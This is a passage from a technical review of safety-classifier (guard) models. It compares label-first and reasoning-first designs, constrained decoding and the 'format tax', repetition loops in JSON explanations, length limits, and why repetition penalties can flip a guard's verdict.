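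ThinkGuard beat Llama Guard 3 by 16 percentage points in accuracy and 27 in macro-F1, but most of this gain came from training on BeaverTails. The critiques themselves added about two points in accuracy and one in macro-F1. They helped more on unfamiliar data, raising F1 from 56.0 to 63.5 on ToxicChat and from 73.8 to 78.7 on WildGuardMix. F1 fell slightly on the other two benchmarks.

ThinkGuard writes its critiques after its verdicts, so the critiques must have improved the verdicts through training. An operator can therefore stop the guard after the label and keep the extra accuracy without risking a loop in the explanation. Open text improved this guard, so it is not only a source of failures.

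The developers also trained versions that explained first and classified afterwards.

| Training examples | Order | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | explanation first | 67.2% | 71.0 | 60.9 |
| 9,000 | label first | 69.9% | 69.9 | 62.6 |
| 15,000 | explanation first | 78.1% | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| 15,000 | label first | 81.2% | 82.3 | 76.4 |

Guards that gave the label first did better than those that explained first in five of the six comparisons. With 15,000 examples, the explanation-first guard did worse than the one trained on labels alone. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, since the table has only one result for each version. The table also doesn't separate wrong verdicts from missing ones, so loops or truncated explanations may account for some of the difference.

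Reasoning before answering did help GPT-4o, which was not trained as a guard. Its accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 61.4% to 69.0%, and its average F1 rose from 64.4 to 71.2. A general model may need to work out how the policy applies, whereas a trained guard has already learned much of this from examples.

### Explanations on request

GuardReasoner, a family of guards from 2025, generates its reasoning before its verdict. Two guards from 2026 let the operator choose whether to generate an explanation.

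YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model with 8-billion-parameter and 0.6-billion-parameter versions, gives its decision in the first token. The paper *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that this token's probability serves as a confidence score, which an operator can use to choose which messages need an explanation. If an operator requested 200-token explanations for the 5% of messages with the least certain decisions, the guard would write an average of 11 tokens per message, compared with 201 if it explained every decision. A repetition loop could affect only the explanations, because the decision comes first.

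Nemotron 3.5, which has 4 billion parameters, can write a reasoning trace before its labels. To keep the traces short, NVIDIA trained it on traces that one large Qwen model had written and another had shortened. On custom text policies, Singh and colleagues measured an average of 33 milliseconds for a complete answer without reasoning, including 17 before the first token. If each extra token took 3 milliseconds, a 200-token trace would add 0.6 seconds, about 18 times as long as the complete answer takes without reasoning.

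Reasoning took Nemotron longer but didn't raise its average F1 on two benchmarks of custom policies, which was 0.85 with and without reasoning. Singh and colleagues recommend the direct mode when speed matters and reasoning traces for audits and policy reviews. Reasoning may still help when a policy changes. In the experiment by Li, Zhao and Xiao, Qwen3-4B detected the removal of a violated rule more often when it reasoned first.

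### The format tax

A guard that reasons inside a JSON record has to solve the problem and follow the format at the same time. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how much this hurts performance. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered first with no required format, then with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same request plus constrained decoding.

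Average accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% with the request and 55.7% with blocking added. The request therefore caused 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Blocking raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% (coincidentally the same number) to 92.2%, but didn't make the answers more accurate.

One likely reason is that a format request changes how much the model writes. The formatted version was shorter in 71% of the paired answers, and the models were most likely to lose a correct answer when its length changed a lot. This loss is avoidable, since three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when asked for a format. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simpler tasks, which probably include most guard decisions.

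*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion about blocking. The table shows its results for two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems alongside the averages from *The Format Tax*.

| Test | Free answer | Format requested | Blocking added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Reddy and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
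| Reddy and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

The results probably disagree because the formats permitted different output. The formats in *The Format Tax* included a field for reasoning. In the main example from Reddy and colleagues, the record has only an answer field, so blocking prevents the model from writing out its working and doesn't just change the layout. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, the constrained model answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, and never reaches the solution, 14.

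Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compared blocked and free output with the same prompt and the same expected format. Blocking the invalid answers matched or improved accuracy. Their proof holds the reasoning fixed and assumes that the format permits the correct answer:

P(correct with blocking) = P(correct without blocking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step of the correct answer. For a one-token label, Z is the label mass. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability of the correct answer. For example, if a guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.60, the wrong label 0.20 and invalid tokens 0.20, blocking the invalid tokens raises the chance of sampling the correct label from 60% to 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

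This seems to conflict with Cook and Song's finding that blocking sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, but the two studies define a right answer differently. The proof treats every answer outside the format as wrong, while Cook and Song's software could find a correct label after an introduction such as "Answer:". If an operator accepts such answers, the constraint has to allow them too.

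Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small test closer to a guard's task, in which four models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. When they allowed only substitutes such as "good" and "bad", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. Restricting the output seems harmless when the permitted labels are what the model would naturally write.

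### Reasoning freely and constraining only the verdict

A guard can avoid most of this conflict by reasoning in ordinary prose and switching to constrained decoding for the label. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the model writes freely until it produces the end-of-text token. The software then continues generation but blocks invalid tokens, so that the model writes a short record containing the answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens. The software also limits the free part, to 600 tokens in most tests, so a loop in the reasoning can't use up the whole output.

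The draft-then-constrain method of Reddy and colleagues uses two passes. The model first writes an unrestricted draft. In the second pass, the draft becomes part of the prompt, and the model writes the final answer under the constraint. The draft makes the permitted tokens more probable, so blocking changes the model's choices less. Reddy and colleagues measure the change at each step as

ln(1 / Z)

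If the permitted tokens have a total probability of 1%, the value is 4.6, and if the draft raises that total to 90%, the value falls to 0.1. Across six models and four sets of problems, this method raised average accuracy from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5%. A smaller model can handle the second pass. On grade-school arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter model writing drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model formatting them did better together than a constrained 14-billion-parameter model.

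Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit. Answering freely and reformatting in a second pass raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Letting the model reason privately before it wrote the formatted answer raised accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11.

A guard's prompt still needs to list the permitted labels. Lee and colleagues left out the combination of blocking with a prompt that gave no information about the format, because it produced incoherent output. This is a rare direct link between constrained decoding and incoherent text, and it suggests that an operator shouldn't rely on blocking to convey the format.

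A forced verdict can also hide a failure. If a guard repeats one sentence for 600 tokens, the software can still make it choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and a parser would record a success even though the reasoning contributed little. The software should therefore log when the reasoning reaches its length limit, so that the operator can send those messages to a person or a second guard.

### How valid JSON can contain a loop

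A JSON schema describes the fields a record must have and what each may contain. It can limit a verdict field to "safe" or "unsafe", but a field for the reason usually accepts any text, so the model can still get stuck repeating itself there.

Once the guard has written the opening quotation mark of the reason, almost every token is valid, and the closing quotation mark is only one option. If the guard starts to repeat "medical advice", each copy fits the schema, so constrained decoding does not block it. The XML format in *The Format Tax* also allows such repetition, because its text fields must contain at least one character but have no maximum length.

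The result depends on the order of the fields and on whether the reason has a limit. The table assumes that the guard loops in the reason field and can write at most 500 tokens in total.

| Fields | Result |
|---|---|
| reason without a limit, then verdict | incomplete record, no verdict |
| verdict, then reason without a limit | incomplete record, but software can recover the verdict |
| reason of at most 300 characters, then verdict | valid record with a loop and a verdict |
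| verdict and a reason code from a fixed list | valid record, no loop possible |

In the third design, the software forces the guard to close the quotation after 300 characters. This protects the verdict but not the explanation, because the record is still valid if the quotation contains 300 characters of repetition.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often models produced a readable record on a task that combines the last letters of eight names. When the record included a free-text reason field and decoding was constrained, Qwen3.5-4B produced a readable record 94.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 93.8%. When the models reasoned outside the record and only the answer was constrained, the rates were 100% and 99.9%. The unreadable records probably reached the length limit before the reason ended, because the model was looping or needed more room.

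Output can also follow the required format without containing any reasoning. When Lee and colleagues forced gpt-5.4-nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points. The model often filled the answer field with a remark about how to solve the problem instead of solving it. It did well in JSON, so developers should test a guard in the format it will use.

### Length limits and stop rules

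A length limit reduces the number of tokens wasted on loops, though it doesn't prevent them. Suppose a normal explanation takes 100 tokens and 1% of explanations loop until they reach the limit. With a limit of 500 tokens, the average length is 104 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it is 181, so the looping 1% would nearly double the guard's total output.

A loop also slows other requests, because it holds memory on the graphics processor for a long time and leaves room for fewer requests at once. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied loops in models that transcribe scanned documents. They found that a single loop can in some cases nearly double the processing time for a whole group of requests. If a guard has to approve each message before the user sees it, this would delay harmless conversations as well.

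The best token limit depends on whether the label or the reasoning comes first. If the label comes first, a low limit cuts off only the ends of some explanations. If the reasoning comes first, a low limit also cuts off useful reasoning, as it did when gpt-5.2 ran out of tokens while checking code. Giving the reasoning its own limit and then generating a constrained verdict avoids the trade-off between cost and missing labels.

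Stop rules can end an output before it reaches the limit. If a guard writes only labels, software can end the output after the line with the category codes. This would have removed the news headlines that Llama Guard and Aegis Guard added to their verdicts. If the guard writes an explanation, software can check for repeated sequences. Using Chen and Wang's definition of a loop, for example, it could end the output after about 60 repeated tokens. Such a rule would miss recursive phrasing, because the words keep changing.

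If the guard has already written a label when the software stops a loop, the software can keep that label. Otherwise it has to force a verdict or retry. Cardoso and colleagues point out that retries and continuous checks for repetition take computing time, so it is better to prevent the loop when possible.

### Why a repetition penalty can change the verdict

Many programs that run language models offer penalties that lower the scores of tokens the model has already used. A repetition penalty lowers the score by a fixed amount, however often the token has occurred. A frequency penalty subtracts more each time:

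new score = old score − c × number of earlier uses

where c sets the strength. This can be dangerous for labels. For a harmless exchange without a refusal, WildGuard's three correct answers are "no", "no" and "no". Suppose that on the third question, whether the reply is harmful, "no" has a score of 3 and "yes" has 1.5. If c is 1, the two earlier uses lower "no" to 1, and the guard answers "yes". The penalty has turned a harmless reply into a harmful one. Category codes have a similar problem, because a list such as "S1,S2,S9" has to repeat the letter S and the comma.

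If the software also counts tokens in the prompt, the labels are penalised from the start because the instructions contain "safe" and "unsafe". A frequency penalty would favour whichever word appears less often in the instructions.

These penalties aren't even reliable against loops. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested two reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. The repetition penalty still left loops in up to about 4% of outputs at low temperatures, and a stronger setting suppressed necessary tokens such as spaces and full stops. The frequency penalty did worse, as the model repeated one token until that token's score fell too far, then did the same with another.

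Ginart and colleagues designed a penalty for repeated sequences. It compares the latest tokens with the previous 512 and lowers the score of a token that would extend a long or recent match. With this penalty, loops almost disappeared and the models' test scores stayed the same, even with greedy decoding. The penalty slowed generation by at most 0.55%.

Ginart and colleagues warn that their penalty may interfere with deliberate repetition. The penalty also favours tokens that haven't occurred recently. At the strength they used, it could change the gap between two tokens' scores by up to about 2.7 points, enough to reverse a close verdict. They didn't test the penalty on guards. An operator who uses any of these penalties should apply it to the explanation but not to the label.

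### Training a model to avoid loops

Cardoso and colleagues tried to remove loops through training. They first trained five models on correct transcriptions in a strict JSON layout, with fields for the header, margin, footer and main text. They then applied DPO to pairs of better and worse transcriptions, using looping transcriptions as the worse ones where possible. The table shows how often each model looped on 496 test pages.

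| Model | Before training | After training on transcriptions | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| gemma-3-4b | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

DPO reduced looping in all five models. Nanonets had the largest relative reduction, 87.6%, but this is weak evidence because it reflects a fall from only eight looping pages to one. Gemma's fall from 80 pages to 20 is stronger evidence. Learning the strict layout wasn't enough on its own, and the smaller Qwen model looped more often after that step.

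DPO doesn't always prevent unstable output. The smallest DPO verifier in the study by Venkatkrishna and colleagues often failed to stop writing, so the choice of worse answers probably matters as much as the training method. The smaller Qwen model also transcribed less accurately after DPO, its score falling from 0.819 to 0.793, while the other four models stayed about the same or improved.

Developers could collect a guard's looping explanations and pair each one with a finished explanation of the same message. Both explanations in a pair should have the same correct label. If most looping examples had the label "unsafe" and most finished ones had "safe", the guard might learn to avoid the word "unsafe" along with the loops.
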